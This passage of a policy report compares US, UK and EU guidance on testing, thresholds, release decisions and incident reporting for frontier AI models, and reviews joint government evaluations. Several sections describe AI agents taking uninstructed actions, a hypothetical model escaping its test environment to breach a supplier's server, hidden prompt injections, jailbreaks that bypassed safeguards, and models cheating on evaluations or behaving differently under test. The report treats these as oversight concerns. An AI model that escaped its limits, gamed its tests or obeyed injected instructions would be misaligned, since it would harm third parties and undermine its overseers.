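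NIST completed a companion document on generative AI on 26 July 2024. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports that NIST announced a first draft on the misuse of foundation models the same day. The US centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that draft and revised it six months later as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). ("Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.) The public could comment until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step, so the draft seems to have stalled when the administration changed.

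The centre issued another draft, on benchmark tests, under its second name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until 31 March 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The centre published its final advice on incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October 2026.

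In Britain, too, the parent department wrote the broadest document. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published this paper, on emerging safety practices at AI companies, days before the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UK institute's own publications are narrower. In November 2024 some of its researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, published a template for a cyber **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In February 2025 the institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

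Independent experts drafted the EU's Code for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. But a company that follows the Code can still breach the Act, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter could shape expectations of developers worldwide.

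The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies whose open-weight models did well in the British cyber tests. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way. Every provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

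ECAT has issued little formal guidance in its own name. The Commission writes the guidelines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), including those on elections (2024) and on protecting minors (2025). These guidelines do not bind platforms, but the Commission can refer to them when judging whether a platform has met its legal duties.

| Document | Author | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
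| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Final since 2023; under revision | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST | Final since July 2024 | Voluntary |
| Misuse guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) | US centre | Second draft, January 2025 | Voluntary |
| Benchmark practices (NIST AI 800-2) | US centre | First draft, early 2026 | Voluntary |
| Key practices for incidents | US centre, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 | Voluntary |
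| Emerging safety practices | UK institute's former parent department | Published October 2023 | Voluntary |
| Cyber safety case template | Researchers at the UK institute and a think tank | Published November 2024 | Research paper |
| Principles for evaluating safeguards | UK institute | Published February 2025 | Voluntary |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Independent experts, for the Commission | Final since July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
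| DSA guidelines on elections and minors | Commission | Published 2024 and 2025 | Non-binding, but relevant to enforcement |

### Identifying risks

Under NIST's framework, an organization starts by describing an AI system's purpose, its users and the people it affects. A hospital that buys a system to sort X-rays can do this because it knows which patients an error could hurt. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do it for every customer, so documents written for developers start by identifying possible harms instead.

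NIST's companion on generative AI lists twelve risks for such a developer, including that models make cyber-attacks easier. The centre's misuse draft asks developers to anticipate how malicious people could use a model. The British template asks for more detail, namely a type of attacker, a target and the help the model would give. One example is a criminal group of average skill that uses the model to get into a regional hospital's network. Each description later becomes the basis of a test.

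The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers that sign it to list possible systemic risks, drawing on sources such as research, past incidents and interviews. The list must include the four risks named in the Code, and developers then write scenarios for each risk. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and any other initiative the office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI institutes. American and British findings could therefore enter the European procedure without any change to the Code.

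Platforms covered by the DSA must assess their systemic risks every year and before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

### Setting thresholds

After identifying a risk, a developer must decide how much of it to accept. NIST's framework leaves this decision to each organisation. The UK's 2023 paper suggested that companies set thresholds in advance and decide what they would do if they reached each one.

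The Code turns that suggestion into a commitment. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define tiers that are "measurable" and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model can do. The signatory must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier any of its models has reached, and describe in advance the protections each tier would require. Signatories choose their own tiers, so two of them could draw different conclusions from the same test result.

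The US government sets a threshold for cyber capabilities but keeps the test secret. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for these capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but cannot work out the answer from public documents.

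De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable but argues that the thresholds that trigger them should be public. She points to export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. A published capability threshold would let developers anticipate a review, and the AI Office and the UK institute could compare it with their own measures. The objection is that capability is harder to express as a number than key length, and that a developer might train its model to score just below the threshold.

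Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply. Suppose a company's tier begins when a model solves 65% of a certain kind of hacking task, and a new model solves 60 of the 100 tasks in the test. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 0.049, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so the model may already be in the tier. The Code requires a "safety margin" for such uncertainties, so a cautious signatory would treat the tier as reached.

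NIST has published a better method for estimating such uncertainty. Its researchers applied generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique that can account for differences in difficulty between questions, to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases they could estimate the uncertainty more precisely than with current techniques. The method doesn't determine where a company should set its risk threshold, but it would help two testers decide whether their results really differ.

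### Testing the model

The American draft on benchmarks explains how to run a test well. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure first, and then choose benchmarks that measure it. The draft focuses on capabilities and on automated tests, in which software gives the model questions and scores its answers. It leaves evaluators to choose which dangers to test for.

The Code lists the dangers but gives less detail on method than the American draft. Its signatories must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Possible methods include simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A developer could use the Code to choose what to test and the American draft to run the benchmarks.

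Much of the work on cyber risk requires more than simple benchmarks, because evaluators need to watch an agent carry out an attack over many steps. A best-practice document that the international network (NAAIMES) published in July 2026 leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, and refers readers to the American draft and other texts for advice on agents. The UK institute has Inspect and its cyber-attack simulations to test agents.

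The British template shows how test results support a decision. If the model fails every task representing a step in the hospital attack, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to help. This argument holds only if the tasks are no harder than the real steps and the testers tried hard enough. If the model succeeds, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

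Signatories of the Code must involve independent evaluators or justify not doing so, and they send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators. They also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge whether the reported scores make sense. By contrast, companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 do not have to publish their audit results and face no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

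### Reducing the risk and deciding on release

The Code lists familiar measures for reducing risk, such as filtering training data, making the model refuse some requests and giving access to vetted users first. It requires these measures to hold up "under adversarial pressure", so a determined user should not be able to get round them easily. The UK institute's principles explain how a developer could show this. The developer would state what the safeguards must prevent and which kinds of attacker they must stop, collect evidence that they do, and plan how to retest them after release.

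A company must also stop thieves from copying the model, since they could then remove the safeguards. The Code requires this protection only while no open-weight model is more capable. Open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that this commitment may end within a year of a model's release. That is sensible if thieves could already download the same capabilities. But a model can be weaker than an open-weight model overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the Code does not explain how to compare capabilities in that case.

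The guidance differs most in substance on the decision to release a model. Under the Code, a company will "only proceed" if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. The commitment also covers developing and using the model, so it still applies if a company keeps a dangerous model for its own staff. NIST's framework also advises organisations to stop development or deployment when the risks are unacceptable, but organisations that use it make no commitment to do so.

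Signatories explain their decision in a Model Report, which they must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report contains a detailed justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how outsiders influenced the decision. The office can therefore challenge a company's reasoning, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the office's approval.

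The American order gives the government time with a model before release but includes no test of whether the risk is acceptable. The framework for these reviews was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to reveal the results or even whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

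### Monitoring after release

Signatories of the Code must keep gathering information about how people use and misuse a model. They give independent evaluators free access to the released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. They must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

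American guidance on this step is at an earlier stage. The US centre held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed the research. The resulting report (NIST, 2026) mainly lists gaps and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies. It describes what is difficult about monitoring but gives developers few instructions. The Code's requirements are firmer, but they also depend on methods that experts are still developing.

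### Reporting incidents

The American practices of October 2026 are the most detailed official advice on what to do when an agent gets out of control during training or testing. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident has a computer system as its target. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, explains that the two can overlap because an agent may break into someone else's system.

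The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should give agents access only to what they need and assume that the agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits. After an incident, operators should replay the agent's actions to check that the repaired controls would have caught them, and restart only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk.

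Under the practices, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. This matters because some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during tests in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS. Operators should also meet any existing legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share further details with the US centre and the NSA. The practices set no deadline for this voluntary report.

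The Code sets deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. They apply even if the company only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
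| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include the chain of events, the cause and the signatory's response.

The two definitions differ when an agent obeys a hostile instruction, such as a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The American practices classify that agent as "instructed", so the event is not a control incident. Under the Code, a serious breach counts whether the agent acted on its own or on an attacker's command. The American practices are broader on near-misses, which companies should also report. Under the Code, a near-miss may require a company to review its risk assessment, but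 it has no reporting deadline of its own.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general guide to cyber incidents for AI. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would bring American guidance closer to covering the range of harms in the Code's table.

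### A model that helps with cyber-attacks

A hypothetical American developer has signed the Code and has an agreement with the US centre. On 1 February 2027 it tests an unreleased model without safeguards. In six of ten attempts, the model breaks into a simulated company network and completes the whole attack. None of the developer's earlier models has ever done this. The developer plans to give the model to a few American partners on 15 March and to release it in the US, the UK and the EU on 3 May.

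In the EU, the developer should already have notified the Commission of the model because of the computing power used to train it. The Code does not require the developer to report the test result on the day it gets it. If six successes in ten put the model in a higher tier, the developer must introduce the protections it planned for that tier and test again. It must approve its overall safety framework by 19 April, two weeks before the release, or within four weeks of notifying the Commission, whichever comes first. It must then get the framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

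The AI Office might first see the full result in the Model Report on 3 May. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter version without delay. Officials could therefore have little time to question the safeguards before the public starts using the model. A developer that wanted to avoid a dispute after release would contact them in February.

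The American order allows earlier contact. The developer can ask whether its model is a covered frontier model and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before the partners receive it, starting on 13 February. The government can help choose the partners, so that a utility or a software company could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems first. If the model finds flaws in widely used software, the developer can report them to a clearinghouse that the order created to check flaws and coordinate repairs. The US centre might also test the model under its agreement.

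In Britain the developer would offer the model to the UK institute. The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to carry out an attack, so its safety case has to rest on the safeguards, which the institute could try to defeat. If American officials again asked the company to withhold a model until they had reviewed it, the institute might have to wait until mid-March, leaving about seven weeks before the public release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

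| Source of the advice or duty | Whom the developer tells | When | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies; the NSA decides whether the model is covered | From 13 February, if it volunteers | No penalty in the order |
| Agreement with the US centre | The US centre | No public deadline | No known legal penalty |
| UK institute's advice | The UK institute | No deadline | No legal penalty |
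| Code of Practice | The AI Office | Framework within five business days of approval; Model Report by 3 May | It can no longer rely on the Code; the office can investigate and fine it under the AI Act |
| DSA, if the model will be part of a designated service | The Commission, on request | Risk assessment complete before the feature launches | A fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue |

Refusing to comply with the American order is not safe even though the order sets no penalty, given the nineteen-day export controls on Anthropic's models. De Mooy thinks companies probably comply because they would lose more by resisting. The developer in this example can calculate its risk more easily under the AI Act, where the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover, than it can calculate its risk from the US government.

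Suppose that on 10 February, during another test, the model leaves its test environment and breaks into a supplier's server. Under the American practices, the developer should stop the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including the actions its controls blocked. People should check the important facts themselves, with help from models of a different family. The developer should then tell the supplier and give the US centre and the NSA an account of what the agent did.

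If the breach is serious, the Code requires the developer to report it to the AI Office by 15 February. The Code covers development before release and use afterwards. A developer might still dispute whether the AI Act applies to a breach in Texas by a model that nobody in Europe can use yet, but it can't make that argument once the model is on sale in the EU.

### Agreement, gaps and conflicts

The documents agree on much of the technical work. They advise developers to test a model before release, examine what it can do without safeguards, have outsiders check the results, and reassess the model when it changes. The Code and the British principles both treat a safeguard as unproven until someone has tried to break it. The American incident practices apply the same idea to the software that monitors agents. A company could follow most of this advice with a single set of tests and records.

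The documents include little about what governments should tell one another. The developer in the example might report the same result to three authorities in three different months, and none of the documents requires one authority to pass it on to another. There is also no common public threshold for a dangerous cyber capability. Britain has no counterpart to the Code's reporting deadlines for frontier models, although its government has said it will examine how to report near-misses.

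A developer that followed only the American advice could break its commitments under the Code. It might complete the 30-day review, release the model and report a serious breach to the US centre three weeks after discovering it. The voluntary American documents would allow all of this, but the Code would also require a Model Report and a report of the breach within five days. A company that followed the Code would not normally go against the American guidance, which leaves it free to do more. The exception may be the advice to preserve extensive records after an incident. National Law Review recommends reconciling that advice with privacy rules on keeping as little personal data as possible, which are strict in the EU.

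Secrecy is more likely to cause a direct conflict. Signatories must tell the AI Office whether a government influenced their decision to release a model, but the American reviews are confidential. The Code lets a company remove information from its Model Report if national security laws require it, which would cover a classified NSA result. The exception may not apply if the company has only promised American officials that it will stay silent, because a promise is not a law. The Code already includes a partial solution, listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods. The developer could run an unclassified test of similar difficulty and report that result to the AI Office, though officials there would have to trust the developer's claim that the two tests were comparable.

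## Joint agreements, joint tests and shared documents so far

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have been promising joint work on AI risk since 2022. The table lists the main promises and what came of each.

| Agreement | What the parties promised | What they have produced | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management (December 2022) | Shared terms, cooperation on standards and measurement tools | A list of terms (2023, revised in 2024) | Apparently lapsed |
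| UK-US memorandum (April 2024) | Joint tests; exchange of research, model access and staff | Two tests before release in 2024; a test of a Chinese model and a paper on evaluation logs in 2026 | In use |
| Dialogue between the US centre and the AI Office (April 2024) | Exchange of scientific information | A technical meeting in July 2024 | Apparently lapsed |
| International network (November 2024) | Common work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion | Three rounds of joint tests; a list of agreed principles; a best-practice document | Active under a new name |

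### Promises between pairs of governments

The EU and the US began by defining shared terms. In December 2022 their Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and senior officials, issued a roadmap that proposed common terminology, cooperation on international standards and shared tools for measuring AI systems. Experts from both sides published a list of 65 terms in May 2023 and revised it in April 2024.

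Such a list prevents some misunderstandings. When an American laboratory calls a model "robust", a European reader needs to know whether the word covers deliberate attacks or only unusual inputs. But officials could not use the list to reconcile their laws. Within weeks of the revision, the EU adopted the AI Act, with its own legal definition of systemic risk. The council's ministers met in April 2024, and the Trump administration does not seem to have revived the forum.

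At that meeting, the EU and the US also announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the US centre. Their experts met in July 2024 to discuss labels for AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and AI for weather modelling. None of these topics required testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The dialogue seems to have ended with the council, leaving the international network as the two bodies' common forum.

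The British and American institutes agreed on more practical work in a memorandum that ministers signed on 1 April 2024. According to AISI, the institutes would test advanced models together and share research, model access and staff. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the UK institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and passed the results to its American counterpart. The post's author suspected that the UK institute had only shallow access, but mainly because Anthropic had not claimed otherwise.

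### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary" tests of biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute chose its own tasks, and they published their findings together on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards before its release on 5 December, and published the results in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

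Both institutes measured cyber capabilities with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The UK institute also graded its challenges by the skill they require, using levels such as "apprentice", which means someone with one to three years of professional experience.

| Model under test | US centre: 40 public challenges | UK institute: apprentice-level challenges |
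|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 46% or 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

The upgraded Claude was slightly behind its best rival in the American results but ahead in the British ones. A month later, the US centre ranked o1 first, while in the British tests o1 was at best level with Claude.

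The choice of tasks partly explains this. The US centre used public competition challenges, whereas 32 of the UK institute's 47 were private, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. In the US test, o1's lead came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. Its lead would have been smaller if the set had included fewer cryptography challenges.

The small number of tasks also makes the scores unstable. One challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points in the American test. When the US centre compared o1 with the upgraded Claude in December, Claude scored 35%, one challenge more than in November. The UK institute's score for the same Claude model rose from 36% to 46%.

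The report gives two British scores for o1 on the 13 apprentice-level challenges, 36% in one part and 46% in another. The higher score is probably correct, because six of 13 is 46% and no whole number of challenges gives 36%.

The institutes agreed more closely about Claude's safeguards. The US institute bypassed them in most cases with public jailbreaks, and the UK institute did so routinely with a mix of public and private ones. But both cautioned that countries differ on which requests a model should refuse.

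The biology results cannot be compared because the UK institute withheld its own both times. The US centre found that the upgraded Claude did well below human experts on most of the centre's multiple-choice questions. With bioinformatics tools, the model sometimes did better than the experts, so testing it without them would have made it look much less capable.

The testers had limited time with each model. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher.

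### Why careful testers get different scores

Two honest testers can measure the same ability and report different scores. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who reports the average success rate per attempt would give it a score of 10%. Another tester allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the second tester would report a score of about 65% on tasks of this kind.

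The scoring rule can also change which model looks more capable. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, while model B always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 70. B leads by 30% to 10% on the average attempt, but A leads by about 65% to 30% if a task counts as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

The o1 report says that in the American cyber test, o1 solved 34.5% of the 40 challenges on an average attempt, and 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough. The difference was modest because o1 failed 22 challenges every time and solved most of the others every time. But one challenge, noisy-crc, counted in full towards the 45% even though o1 solved it only once in ten attempts.

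The ranking of two comparison models depended on how success was counted. On the average attempt, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.2% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 25.8%. When one successful attempt was enough for a task to count as solved, Sonnet scored 32.5% and o1-preview 35%. Both differences are well within the statistical error, so neither ranking is reliable.

Whether to count any success in ten attempts or use the average attempt depends on the attack. The institutes used the any-of-ten rule for tasks where a user can easily tell whether the model has succeeded. For example, a criminal trying to decode a stolen file can make ten attempts and check each result, so one success is enough. An attacker inside a well-guarded network may trigger an alarm on the first failure, so the average attempt is a better guide.

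In the most recent British-American test, in July 2026, the institutes ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the UK institute's 32-step attack simulation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models had done so in six and seven. The any-of-ten rule would have hidden this difference, because all of them would have passed.

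The institutes avoided this problem by also reporting how far the models got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 succeeded only once, so its true success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%.

Cooperation between the two institutes had changed since 2024. They published one set of results for Kimi K3 under both names, whereas the earlier reports had put two separate sets side by side. However, Kimi K3 was a Chinese model that had already been on the market for a week. The US centre was under instructions at the time to stop publishing its assessments, and the Kimi K3 report is the second known exception for a Chinese model, after GLM-5.2. It therefore does not show that the two institutes could still publish a joint test of an unreleased American model.

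### The network's three rounds of testing

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), they promised to work on common best practices for testing and to "facilitate shared approaches" to interpreting the results. The plans for all four areas of work include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share a particular result.

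The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in time for the launch. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts not in a given text, and on its use of several languages. The second round, in February 2025, compared the safety of models' answers in ten languages. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the members learned from these exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

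The third round, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission took part, but the US centre did not. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as the EU's participant and does not mention ECAT, which has no seat in the network.

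Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were requests for an agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group tested whether the agent would notice a danger by itself. In one of these, a user asked it to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

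The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The better of the two passed about 57% in its best language, while the best pass rates for conversations in an earlier round were about 99%. The results suggest that models are less safe as agents, but the two rounds used different models and topics. The agents also did not necessarily do harm in every task they failed, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

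The testers also had two other models judge the agents' behaviour and compared their judgements with human reviewers'. The models disagreed with the reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. An evaluator who relied only on the models would therefore tend to rate agents as safer than human reviewers would.

The UK institute led the part on cyber-attacks. Together with the AI Office and the Australian participants, it ran two open models on two public sets of challenges, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of challenges made the most difference. One model solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode but only about 10% of those in Cybench, which the US centre had used to test o1.

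Repeated attempts mattered more here than they had for o1. One model solved 49% of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 57%. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so evaluators with little money might stop there, although this advice is based on only two models.

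Such findings can go out of date quickly, as the effect of token limits shows. In the 2025 test, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, though the testers warned that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit. A year later, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to advance.

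The published accounts of the third round disagree about the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The UK institute's summary says higher temperatures made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other, but the full report has the two models reversed. The full report is probably right because it contains the underlying analysis. The agents also ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

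### A new name and a first best-practice document

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK became the network's coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

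British and American officials describe the purpose of the renamed network differently. Narayan, speaking for Britain, said the network's mission was to build trust in AI. The US centre said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to counter authoritarian influence. Officials with different aims can still agree on how to measure a model, and the US centre hosted the San Diego meeting.

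AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement that the network's members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, state the uncertainty in their results, and consider different languages and cultures. They left open whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the network's consensus on this point because it already requires such scenarios.

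Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It builds on the US centre's draft on benchmarks and refers to the Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. An evaluator who works for both American and European developers can therefore use it alongside both texts.

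According to the document, evaluators comparing models should always score them all in the same way, but may need to give each one different instructions to see the best it can do. They should develop these instructions on tasks other than those used for the published score. Otherwise the instructions may suit the test questions and little else.

As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for these adjustments and the rest for the final score, but it notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. With a set of 40 challenges, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, and each would be worth at least eight percentage points.

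The document advises evaluators to run each task several times, choose a scoring rule that fits what they want to measure, and record the number of attempts and the rule. For a risk assessment, they might report the worst case instead of the average. The document sets no standard number of attempts or default scoring rule, so two evaluators can both follow it and publish scores of 10% and 65% for the same model. A reader could then use the recorded choices to find out why the scores differ.

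The members also disclose some technical problems they have not solved. They do not know which checks an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether a cheaper version of a test is acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and they have no established way to measure this if its output does not mention being tested. Cheating is another common source of error, for example when a model looks up the answers online. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Testers who read the records of each run and remove successes achieved by cheating will report lower scores than those who do not.

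The largest omission is how to interpret results, which the document puts outside its scope even though the members promised shared approaches to this in 2024. Two governments could both follow the document, agree that a model completes six of ten simulated attacks, and still disagree about whether its developer should release it.

Several members have published shorter papers on the open questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's advice on testing a complete product and France's advice on setting priorities. The Canadian institute recommends openness about methods, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train their models on the test. The AI Office's safety unit has also contributed, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The network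 plans to cover agents next.

### New institutes and agreements in 2026

The UK institute has added to its bilateral agreements while coordinating the network. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia's new AI Safety Institute on joint research, best practice for testing and staff exchanges. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* notes that the two countries had already signed a memorandum on online safety in 2024, covering subjects such as illegal content and child safety. Together the agreements cover frontier models and online platforms.

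On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to set up its own institute, and three weeks later the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, report that it started as a "virtual" institution with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. The institute will have no regulatory powers. It is already in contact with British and French institutes and the AI Office.

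The German institute could give the AI Office another source of technical evidence. It is also one more body that a developer may have to deal with in Europe. The German government says the institute should complement the EU's system without duplicating it, but had not fully settled the institute's long-term scope by August.

### Joint guidance from security agencies

National cybersecurity agencies agreed on common advice sooner and across more countries. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They advise developers, for instance, to protect a model from theft and to release it only after a security evaluation.

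The agencies had some advantages over the AI institutes. Many had worked together for years, and they could adapt established advice on software. They also dealt mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers, where their interests largely coincide. They did not have to agree on how dangerous a model's capabilities could become before its developer should withhold it.

Smaller groups of agencies have since published more specialised advice. In April 2024, agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. Advice on protecting the data behind AI systems followed in May 2025. Advice on using AI in industrial control systems came out in December 2025, and German and Dutch agencies were among its contributors. This work continued under President Trump. European countries have taken part through their national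 agencies, so agreement did not require the AI Office or ECAT.

### The Commission's arrangement with Ofcom

In ECAT's field, the closest British partner is Ofcom, the online safety regulator. In May 2024, Ofcom and the Commission department that enforces the Digital Services Act signed an administrative arrangement to exchange technical expertise and best practice, train staff together and carry out joint studies. The subjects include protecting minors, platforms' transparency and the effect of algorithms on systemic risks, which ECAT studies.

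This arrangement is a better way to develop common guidance on recommender systems than the international network, whose members mainly test models. Ofcom and ECAT could agree, for example, on how to set up teenagers' test accounts on a video platform and how to classify the videos recommended to them. If the British accounts received far fewer harmful videos than the European ones, both regulators could ask the platform why it had not used the same protections everywhere.

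The arrangement keeps the two legal systems separate and creates no common duty for platforms, so each regulator still has to prove a breach of its own law, even if both used the same test. Such feeds are outside the US centre's remit, so a transatlantic version of the arrangement would need a different American partner.

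## Why coordination is difficult

### Opposed aims

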